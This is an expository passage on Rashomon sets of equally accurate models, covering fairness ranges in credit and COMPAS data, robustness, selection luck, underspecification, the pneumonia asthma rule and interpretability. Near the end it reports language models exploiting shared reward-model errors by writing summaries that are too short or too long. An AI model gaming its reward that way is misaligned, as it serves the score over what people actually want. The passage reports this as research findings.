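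### Building the criterion into training

The usual alternative is to build the criterion into training. The lender could add a penalty to the objective equal to a weight times the size of the gap. With a weight of 0.05, "A" still has the lower objective, 0.286 compared with 0.29 for "A and B". With any weight above 0.08, "A and B" has the lower objective. The lender would have to guess a weight, train, check the result and perhaps try again.

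An organisation could instead limit the gap between groups, but then it has to know what gap is acceptable. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, argue that organisations often find this harder than saying how much performance they can give up. A bank may not know what difference in risk scores between groups is acceptable, but it can easily name an acceptable default rate. To search a Rashomon set, an organisation only has to say how much performance it can give up.

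A list of models also lets people select by criteria that are hard to write into an objective. *Efficient Rashomon Set Approximation for Decision Trees* mentions restrictions on which features a model may use and requirements specific to a field. A doctor could read through a shortlist of trees and reject those that make no medical sense. If the criterion changes, nobody has to recompute the set.

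Unlike searching the set, training with the criterion can find a much fairer model just outside the tolerance, and it works for kinds of model whose Rashomon sets nobody can list. Jabbar Zare and colleagues studied hybrid models, which apply readable rules to some people and send the rest to a black box. They found that some demographic groups got the readable rules much less often than others. When they added a limit on this gap to training methods that find exact optima, the gap shrank considerably, with little effect on accuracy or size.

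### Finding the extremes without a list

Someone who wants only the fairest and least fair models in the set does not need to list the others. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon Sets*, use a general-purpose optimisation solver. They first ask it for the lowest error rate that any model of the chosen kind achieves. They then ask it to

minimise the gap between the groups, subject to
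size of the model ≤ a chosen limit
error rate ≤ lowest error rate + ε

Reversing the sign of the gap gives the other extreme. When the solver finishes, it has proved that no model within these limits has a more extreme gap in either direction. However, each new criterion, size limit or tolerance needs another run, though the solver can start from earlier solutions.

Langlade and colleagues applied this to scoring systems and to decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin. Each step in their diagrams compares a weighted sum of features with a cutoff, so the diagrams are harder to read than ordinary decision trees. The table shows results for predicting whether credit card holders in Taiwan will default. The gap is the share of men the model predicts will default minus the same share for women. Size is the number of non-zero coefficients in a scoring system, or the number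 of tests in a diagram. The tolerance is a percentage of the difference between the best model's error rate and the error rate from always predicting the more common outcome.

| Kind of model | Size limit | Tolerance | Lowest gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system | 15 | 1% | −0.160 | 0.059 |
| Scoring system | 15 | 20% | −0.236 | 0.137 |
| Scoring system | 9 | 1% | no such model | no such model |
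| Scoring system | 9 | 10% | −0.124 | −0.009 |
| Decision diagram | 7 | 1% | −0.279 | 0.193 |
| Decision diagram | 4 | 1% | −0.272 | 0.181 |

Among scoring systems with up to 15 coefficients and almost the same accuracy on the training data, one predicts default 16 percentage points more often for women, and another predicts it 6 points more often for men. A developer who looks only at accuracy could end up with either.

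A tighter size limit leaves fewer models to choose from. For COMPAS, every scoring system with at most five coefficients and a tolerance of 20% predicted re-offending more often for African Americans than for everyone else, by at least 18.7 percentage points on average. Developers usually limit a model's size to keep it readable, but here the limit excluded every model that predicted re-offending at similar rates for the two groups.

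Which group a model favours can also depend on the measure of fairness. Langlade and colleagues found that, on US census data, every scoring system with fewer than 20 coefficients predicted high incomes more often for men. But some small scoring systems favoured women under equal opportunity, a criterion that compares predictions only for men and women who really had high incomes.

These ranges are useful in US disparate-impact cases, where a company that defends a disparity as a business necessity can lose if a less discriminatory alternative would serve it as well. An auditor can offer a fairer model from the set as that alternative, and a company can cite a solver's proof that the set contains none as evidence for its defence.

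That evidence depends on the limits the company chose. From the fourth row of the table, Langlade and colleagues conclude that discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable" for scoring systems of that size and accuracy. But each figure is an average over five random samples of 500 people, and the highest gaps averaged −0.009 with a standard deviation of 0.108. If all five of those gaps had been zero or below, their standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.02, so in at least one sample some qualifying scoring system predicted default more often for men. Some of the decision diagrams also favour women and others favour men, so a company that could use a decision diagram would have trouble calling the disparity necessary.

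Reading a single model can reveal direct discrimination. One of the example scoring systems gives 5 points for each of two months with a late payment and 2 points for being a woman, and predicts default when the total exceeds 10. A woman with both late payments scores 12 and is predicted to default, while a man with the same record scores 10 and is not. The solver can then check whether an equally accurate system exists without those 2 points.

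### How much disparity can fall at similar accuracy

Coston and colleagues designed their method for organisations that already have a model. It takes that model's average loss as the standard and looks for the smallest disparity among models that perform about as well. They audited COMPAS and found that it produced larger disparities between Black and white defendants than any model in the set they searched. A model could therefore be about as accurate as COMPAS with smaller disparities.

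Most lenders learn whether people repay only if they lend to them. Everyone in the lender's 100 records received a loan, so a rule with no gap among those people could have a large one among all applicants. To address this, Coston and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes from accepted applicants with similar features. On credit data, they used these estimates to build a model with smaller disparities than the existing one. The method assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, the lender's past decisions were unrelated to whether they would repay. This assumption fails if loan officers acted on something they noticed in interviews and never wrote down.

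Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, ask how far disparity could fall if the model did not have to follow any particular form. They start with the most accurate possible predictions and treat every way of reversing some of them as a separate model. Reversing the prediction for someone whose probability of the outcome is p adds, on average,

|2p − 1| ÷ number of cases

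to the error rate. For a person with a 50% chance of default, a reversal costs nothing, and for someone with an 80% chance, it adds 0.6 of an error. Finding the fairest model then amounts to reversing the cheapest predictions that narrow the gap until it closes or the tolerance runs out.

On two of the three datasets, one about credit in Germany and one about health, this removed the whole gap in positive predictions between two groups and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the census data, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points.

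A rule model may not be able to match these figures. Under rule "A", the lender refuses 17 of 40 recent immigrants and 33 of 60 others. Dai and colleagues' method could nearly close the gap by accepting eight of the nine people in the second group who have only a missed payment. A rule based on A and B must treat all nine the same, because their features are identical. The method also uses group membership to decide which predictions to reverse, and legal scholars disagree about how far US law allows this. The results are best read as a limit on what any model could achieve.

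Dai and colleagues also showed why a deliberate search matters. When they drew models at random from the set, the typical one was much less fair than the fairest. On the German data, with a tolerance of two percentage points, the best 2.5% of random models had a gap at least 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. A developer would need about 40 draws, on average, to get one. On the health data, random draws from all possible models were less effective than random draws from linear models, probably because thousands of separate reversals tend to cancel out, while changing one coefficient moves many people's predictions in the same direction. Changing one test in a decision tree does that too, so sets of trees may also vary widely in fairness.

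Listing a set of trees and then comparing them uses group membership only to judge finished models, so it avoids the most disputed use of that information. It also doesn't depend on chance.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, are less optimistic about the Rashomon set. They argue that some of its promises remain unfulfilled partly because methods for sampling the set are weak, a problem that complete lists of trees can overcome. Two of their other reasons would still apply with a complete list. Organisations normally give a limited number of places to the people with the lowest predicted risk, and structural biases can make every good model rate some qualified people as risky. In the loan example, no choice among the four rules will help the eight applicants who had both problems and repaid.

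### Comparing the set with specialised methods

Researchers have built special training methods that each target a single property, such as fairness, stability, robustness or privacy. In *The Rashomon Set Has It All* (2025), Ethan Hsu and colleagues tested whether people need those methods. They computed complete Rashomon sets of sparse decision trees for tabular datasets from high-stakes settings. Using seven metrics across the four properties, they then checked whether each set contained a tree as good as the models from the leading specialised methods. The set almost always contained a tree that matched or beat the specialised method.

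This is less surprising given that a specialised method usually returns one model, while the search takes the best of thousands or millions. The result is still useful, because an analyst who has computed the set can search it before learning a separate method for each criterion. The exceptions were few, so an analyst could reserve specialised methods for cases where the search finds nothing good enough.

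However, the finding is about which trees the set contains, and a developer still has to recognise the right one using limited data. It applies to small trees on tabular data, and provides little evidence about tasks where no small tree is accurate.

A developer can search the set for trees with fewer leaves, which carry less information about the training data, but cannot find differential privacy this way. Differential privacy, the standard formal guarantee, limits how much one person's record can change the probability of each possible result. It is a property of the whole procedure that produced the model, so nobody can establish it by inspecting a finished tree. A developer who needs it must add a measured amount of randomness to the search itself.

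### Switching models when inputs become unreliable

Short rule lists are easy to fool. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which Hsu wrote with a different group, proves that changing a few yes/no features in each case is enough to do serious damage. The number of changes is at most

l + I − 1

where l is the largest number of conditions in any one rule, and I is the position of the first rule that makes a different prediction from the one at the top. If every rule has a single condition, one change per case is enough. The reason is that a false entry can satisfy the top rule, which decides the case before any other rule applies. The guaranteed damage is greatest when both outcomes are common. The theorem lets an attacker alter any feature, which is harsher than most real situations, since applicants can't easily falsify their age.

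Other models in the Rashomon set may still work when the one in use fails. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls this reactive robustness: an organisation that notices a problem switches to another near-optimal model without retraining. How much the switch can help is subject to a simple limit. On the altered cases,

difference between two models' error rates ≤ share of cases on which they disagree

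If two models make the same prediction about a case, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates can differ only because of cases where they disagree.

Suppose the lender uses rule "A" and applicants learn to hide missed payments. All 50 people with a missed payment now appear to have a clean record, so "A" accepts everyone, including all 50 defaulters.

| Rule | Disagreement with "A" on the original records | Disagreement with "A" on the altered records | Error rate on the altered records |
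|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | 50% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 26% |
| A and B | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| A or B | 10% | 50% | 26% |

"A and B" makes the same predictions as "A" on the altered records, so it fails just as badly. "B" and "A or B" still catch people by their account age and are as accurate as before.

The researchers tested this on complete sets of sparse trees. They found every possible change to the inputs that made the best tree wrong, and ran the other trees on the altered cases. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on the original data had a strong tendency to be more accurate on the altered data, and the most robust trees were among those that disagreed a lot. But disagreement on the original data is only a rough guide to robustness. In the loan example, "A and B" and "A or B" are equally far from "A" on the original records, but only "A or B" still gives the right answer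 after the inputs are altered. A large set may also offer little protection if its trees differ only in where they cut the same features.

The lender has to notice that something is wrong and work out which rule now does better, but it doesn't have to understand how applicants are hiding missed payments. Defaults can take years to appear, so it may have to investigate a sample of applications. Attackers may also adapt, though the researchers note that fooling several varied models at once currently takes a lot of computation and may sometimes be impossible. Keeping the alternative models secret makes them harder still to fool and reveals less about the training data.

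### Whether one tree can have several good properties

*The Rashomon Set Has It All* judged each property separately, so the lender may still find that the fairest tree in a set is easy to fool, or that the most robust one is unfair.

| Rule | Gap in refusals (percentage points) | Error rate if applicants hide missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| A | −12.5 | 50% |
| B | +20.8 | 26% |
| A and B | 0 | 50% |
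| A or B | +8.3 | 26% |

"A and B" is the fairest rule but stops working when applicants hide missed payments, while "A or B" keeps working but refuses recent immigrants more often. No rule is best on both fairness and robustness, so the lender has to decide which matters more, or use "A and B" and switch to the less fair "A or B" if applicants start hiding missed payments.

A larger set is more likely to contain a tree that meets several criteria at once. If 1% of trees are fair enough, 1% are robust enough and the two properties are unrelated, one tree in 10,000 has both. A set of 12,800 trees, the size of one COMPAS set, would contain about one such tree, and a set of 10⁸ would contain about 10,000. But if the properties conflict, even a huge set may contain none. With a complete list of the trees, the lender can set a minimum standard for each criterion and check whether any tree meets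 them all on the lender's own records.

### Choosing the best of a hundred million

The more models a developer compares, the more likely it is that the winner was partly lucky. Suppose a set contains 10⁸ trees, and the lender measures each tree's error rate on 5,000 fresh cases that played no part in computing the set. For one tree chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than t with probability at most

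2 × e^(−2nt²)

where n is the number of cases. With N trees, the probability that at least one measurement is that far off is at most N times as large. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05.

| Trees scored on 5,000 fresh cases | How far off any measured error rate could be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 percentage points |
| 10 | 2.4 |
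| 10⁸ | 4.7 |
| 10¹² | 5.6 |

The margin grows slowly, but at 4.7 percentage points it is larger than the tolerance that defines many Rashomon sets, so the lender can't use this guarantee to tell which of the 10⁸ trees is really the most accurate.

Fairness figures are even less certain because they compare smaller groups. If 1,000 of the 5,000 people belong to a minority, the measured refusal rates could be off by 10.7 percentage points for the minority and 5.3 for everyone else, so a tree with a measured gap of zero could have a true gap of 16 points.

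These are worst-case figures. Trees that make the same predictions on the fresh cases count only once, and near-optimal trees often agree, which reduces the effect of luck. But luck can be a serious problem even in less extreme cases. Suppose all 10⁸ trees really have a gap of 10 percentage points, refusal rates are near one half, and each tree's measurement is independently off by a random amount. The standard error of the gap is then about 1.8 points. For roughly one tree in 10⁸, the measured gap will be 5.6 standard errors below the true gap, or almost zero. The search will pick that tree even though it is no fairer than the rest.

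Scoring the trees on the training data is riskier, because the same cases determined which trees got into the set. N therefore has to be the number of all trees the program could have chosen. For trees of depth at most 4 on 20 features, that is about 8.4 × 10¹⁸, and the margin on 5,000 training cases rises to 6.9 percentage points.

Langlade and colleagues measured fairness on training samples of only 500 people, so luck probably explains part of the wide ranges they found. The ranges narrowed with larger samples. Dai and colleagues also cite work by Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas suggesting that when developers search for a less discriminatory model, the one they find may be less fair to new people.

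The developer can avoid this problem by dividing the data into three parts. The developer computes the set on the first part, scores the trees and chooses one on the second, and uses the third only to test the chosen tree. With 5,000 test cases, the margin for that tree is 1.9 percentage points, however many trees the developer searched. Testing a shortlist of ten raises the margin only to 2.4 points. But if the chosen tree does poorly on the test and the developer goes back for another, the original guarantee no longer holds, because the test cases have become part of the search.

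Small datasets make this difficult. The lender's 100 records are too few to divide, and the zero gap under "A and B" depends on 16 recent immigrants and 24 others. If two more immigrants had both problems, the gap would be five percentage points. A regulator given such a figure should ask how many models the lender compared, and whether the figure comes from records the lender didn't use to choose the model.

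## Whether the search can find models that behave well on unfamiliar inputs

Testing a chosen model on fresh cases protects a developer from picking one that did well only by luck, but only if future cases resemble the test cases. The lender's student applicants did not resemble its past applicants, and the old records gave no reason to prefer rule A or rule B for them.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If the process selects models only by that performance, its choice among them is arbitrary, and it may return one that fails in use even when an equally accurate one would have worked.

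They tested this on systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They retrained the models with changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed, and then ran stress tests, each of which probes one behaviour. In every application, models with the same ordinary test performance differed on the stress tests.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the most accurate model has to use the wrong pattern because of how the training data are structured. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retrained models should all show the same defect if the failure is structural, whereas they vary if the cause is underspecification.

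If the task is underspecified, the Rashomon set may already contain a model that behaves well on unfamiliar inputs with no loss of accuracy. But if the failure is structural, a model that behaves well scores worse on the records and may fall outside the tolerance.

### The asthma rule

A well-known medical case is mostly of the structural kind. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A rule-learning program found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because these patients usually went straight to intensive care, which worked well enough to bring their risk below that of other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send them home, they would have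 lost the care that lowered their risk.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided against using them on patients. Although they knew how to correct the asthma problem, they worried that the networks had learned other patterns like it that nobody could see.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets and tested it on the other 4,352. The model adds up a separate score for each feature, plus extra terms for some pairs of features. Like the logistic regression in the original project, it learned the asthma pattern. It also treated chest pain and chronic lung disease as signs of lower risk, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. An expert can delete the asthma score, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

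Whether an expert could instead pick a better model from a Rashomon set depends on which of those two repairs the expert wants. Of the 14,199 patients in the dataset, 1,542 died, so a tree that predicts survival for everyone has an error rate of 0.109. With λ = 0.01, the best objective is therefore at most 0.119, and a multiplicative tolerance of 5% allows an increase of at most 0.006.

Suppose 500 of the patients had asthma, 25 of them died, and 40 of the 500 had other danger signs that would lead a tree that ignored asthma to predict death. Ignoring asthma then adds at most 40 errors, or 0.003 to the error rate, so the tree probably stays in the set and the expert can choose it with almost no loss of accuracy. But a tree that treats all 500 as high-risk makes 475 errors on them, compared with 25 for a tree that predicts survival, which adds 0.032 to its error rate and puts it far outside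 the set. The search can find a model without the dangerous rule, but the expert would have to add the medically correct rule by hand.

Leaving out asthma may not be enough either. The data also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a tree could use those to pick out many of the same patients.

Whether to repair a model also depends on what it is for. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know which patients will die given the care they normally get.

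### What a search for a safer model needs

A search can return only models of the chosen kind that fall within the chosen tolerance. It cannot find the right pattern if the permitted trees are too small to express it or if the records contradict it.

Someone also has to state the wanted behaviour precisely enough for a test to detect violations. D'Amour and colleagues call such a statement a contract. For example, "having asthma never lowers the predicted risk" is a usable contract, while "handle asthma sensibly" is too vague to test.

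The test then has to include the inputs that matter. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. The first compares performance between groups. The second measures performance on data that differ in a chosen way, such as scans from a different machine. The third alters an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. In the pneumonia data, a comparison between groups would have missed the problem, because the asthma rule was accurate for the asthma patients in the records. Changing "no asthma" to "asthma" for a single patient would have exposed it, because the predicted risk would have fallen.

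### Checking a tree on every possible input

If a tree is small, a program can check that contract for every possible patient, so nobody has to choose test cases. For example, a tree might first test for asthma and predict low risk if the patient has it. It would then predict high risk for other patients with low blood pressure and low risk for the rest.

Asthma can lower a prediction only if some patient reaches a low-risk leaf with asthma and would reach a high-risk leaf without it. The program therefore compares every low-risk leaf on an "asthma" path with every high-risk leaf on a "no asthma" path. If the two paths contradict each other only about asthma, the tree breaks the contract. Here the low-risk leaf for asthma and the high-risk leaf for low blood pressure form such a pair, because a patient with low blood pressure is predicted to be low-risk with asthma and high-risk without it.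 A tree that tests only blood pressure passes because asthma doesn't affect its predictions.

A tree with eight leaves needs at most 16 of these comparisons, although 46 yes/no features allow about 7 × 10¹³ different patients. This takes little enough computation to filter a set of 10⁸ trees. The result is also a proof about each tree, so unlike a measured fairness gap, it does not become less reliable when the developer searches more trees.

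The proof covers only what the features record. If nobody entered a patient's asthma in the system, the tree cannot use it. Passing the check also doesn't show that a tree is accurate, since a tree that predicts high risk for everybody passes. That tree doesn't fit the records, but several trees may fit them, satisfy the contract and still make different predictions for an unfamiliar kind of patient.

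The check also depends on an expert thinking of the right contract. Reading the model can help, as it did when Caruana and colleagues noticed the scores for chest pain and lung disease.

### Small shifts and large ones

Without a contract, a developer can still rely on the guarantee mentioned earlier for tiny changes in the mix of cases. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves that every model within ε/2 of the best before a shift is within ε of the best after it, provided that

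KL(old inputs ‖ new inputs) ≤ ε² ÷ 8

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The theorem assumes that the loss on each case is between 0 and 1, and that only the mix of inputs changes, so people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome as before. It applies to the whole population, not to a sample.

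The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which no group's share of the population can change by more than √(KL ÷ 2). Under the theorem's condition, this is at most ε/4. A model's error rate can therefore rise by at most ε/4 and the best achievable score can fall by at most ε/4, so the gap between them grows by at most ε/2.

With ε = 0.04, the divergence can be at most 0.0002, which is why a group that made up half of the applicants in the earlier example could grow only to about 51%. People unlike anyone in the old population can make up only about one applicant in 5,000 if the rest of the mix is unchanged.

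The lender's move to students far exceeds this. The share of applicants with only a young account rises from 10% to 90%, which gives a divergence of at least 1.75. The theorem would need an ε of about 3.7, but an error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee here.

The pneumonia case violates the other assumption. If a hospital starts sending asthma patients home, their risk of dying rises even though the mix of patients hasn't changed. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a model stays close to the best available one, and all the models may have become worse.

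Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a result in the opposite direction. Suppose a simplified account of the data has nearly the same average loss as the true pattern, within ε₀, but its loss is higher by δ on some kind of case. If a share λ of the data moves to that kind of case, the simplified account does worse than the true pattern by at least

λδ − ε₀

With δ = 0.6, ε₀ = 0.01 and half of the data moved, the difference is at least 0.29. A model can therefore be almost perfectly accurate on the old data and fail badly after a large shift towards inputs it handles poorly.

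### Image models that a person can choose between

Researchers have extended choosing from a set of near-optimal models to neural networks, although nobody can list all the near-optimal networks for a task. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work with concept bottleneck models for classifying images. These models first predict concepts that people can name, such as "stripes" or "paws", and then use those concepts to predict what the picture shows.

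The method trains ten models at once. They share one fixed image network, and each has its own small set of adjustable parts. The training objective penalises the largest errors among the ten and rewards the models for predicting different concepts. A model counts as near-optimal if its combined error on concepts and classes is within 0.03 of a reference model's.

Feng and colleagues suggest that their approach to choosing among equally accurate models might extend to robustness under changed conditions, but they did not test this. They did find large differences in fairness between such models, as well as differences in the concepts the models use. On animal photographs, they listed the ten most important concepts for each of ten near-optimal models. The lists covered 59 different concepts, compared with 43 for ten models trained separately from different random seeds. One model relied heavily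 on "jungle" to recognise deer. A user who distrusts that can switch to another of the ten that puts less weight on it and is about as accurate. Feng and colleagues warn that a developer could pick whichever model looks best afterwards, and recommend fixing the criteria in advance and reporting all the models.

This search is weaker than a search over small trees. If none of ten models is acceptable, an acceptable one may still exist. A person can read how the concepts lead to the answer, but a neural network detects the concepts from pixels, and no one can check the network on every possible photograph.

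*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains several models on one task and pushes each to respond to different features. In a test on questions about pictures, three models gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different visual clues. This shows that the task is ambiguous, and a person or more data is needed to determine which clue is right.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains models that fit the labelled examples but disagree on unlabelled examples from the new setting, then uses a few labels from that setting to choose between them. The method did substantially better than alternatives when the original data left the task highly ambiguous.

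The lender could likewise lend to nine students chosen at random from the 900 on whom "A" and "B" disagree, then adopt the rule that was right more often. If 20% of such students would default, it would choose the wrong rule only about 2% of the time. If 45% would default, it would do so 38% of the time, but the choice would matter much less.

A few labels are valuable here because the lender collects them where the rules disagree. A hospital can't do this for asthma, because it would have to send asthma patients home to see who died. Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical, so the hospital depends on experts who can state the contract.

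### Decision policies and reward models

The same problem affects systems that take a series of actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural-network policies to drive a simulated taxi through five jobs without running out of fuel. All learned from the same expert decisions and differed only in random seed.

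Gross and colleagues proved that 82 of the policies behaved identically on the five-job task, using a program that computes every situation a policy can reach. They then gave five of these policies more jobs. The table shows the probability that each policy completed all its jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
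| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

No test on five jobs could have separated these policies, because they behaved identically there. A developer who expected seven jobs could run the exact check on the seven-job task and pick policy 2. For ten jobs, none of the five policies works alone. But Gross and colleagues found that the taxi can always complete all ten if it chooses correctly, at each step, among the actions the five policies would take. Finding the correct choices requires a complete mathematical model of the taxi's world, which developers rarely have outside simulations.

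Reward models are closer to the problem of making AI systems do what people want. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose between its answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size. The models in each group of 25 were nearly equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different initial training runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

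Combining five reward models gave better results than using one, especially when they came from different initial training runs. But combining them did not stop the language model from exploiting mistakes that all five shared. Summaries became too short when the training rewarded factual accuracy and too long when it rewarded general quality.

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, directly tests whether searching a Rashomon set produces a better-aligned AI system, either with rule models or with neural networks. A direct test would build a set of equally accurate models, choose one by a stated standard of intended behaviour, and compare it with a randomly chosen one in situations not used to make the choice. The results on small trees show that a search can enforce a precise constraint, but not that it can find a model that behaves well when nobody can write down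 what good behaviour is.

### Several explanations of one network

A developer who could read a neural network's reasoning as easily as a decision tree's could also reject networks that reason badly. Mechanistic interpretability tries to make this possible by working out which steps a network carries out and where. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's standard tests lead to a single explanation.

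The researchers trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true or only the second is. The network was small enough for the researchers to test every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR on its own.

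One study found 85 circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of simple logical steps. The study also started from two possible procedures and looked for places in the network that matched them. It found 159 perfect matches in total, with some for each procedure. Across the main experiments with different network sizes, no network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

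A Rashomon set contains many models that fit one dataset, but once the lender has picked a tree, the steps it follows are settled. The problem Méloux and colleagues found is different, because they kept both the network and its behaviour fixed and still got many incompatible explanations of how it worked. An overseer of a neural network therefore faces both problems. Other networks would have fitted the data equally well, and the chosen network has several explanations that pass the same tests.

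The experiments used toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they think someone would have to show why. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. They also discuss the view that an explanation need not be unique if it correctly predicts what the network will do and how to change it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a more basic concern. Several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a similar result, in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, testing it against specific alternatives and reporting its uncertainty.

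A hospital that wanted to reject networks in which asthma lowers the predicted risk should therefore not rely on a single mechanistic explanation. It could change the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" in many patients' records and check whether the predicted risk falls. This test works for both networks and trees, but for a large network, finding no drop would rule out the pattern only for the patients tested.
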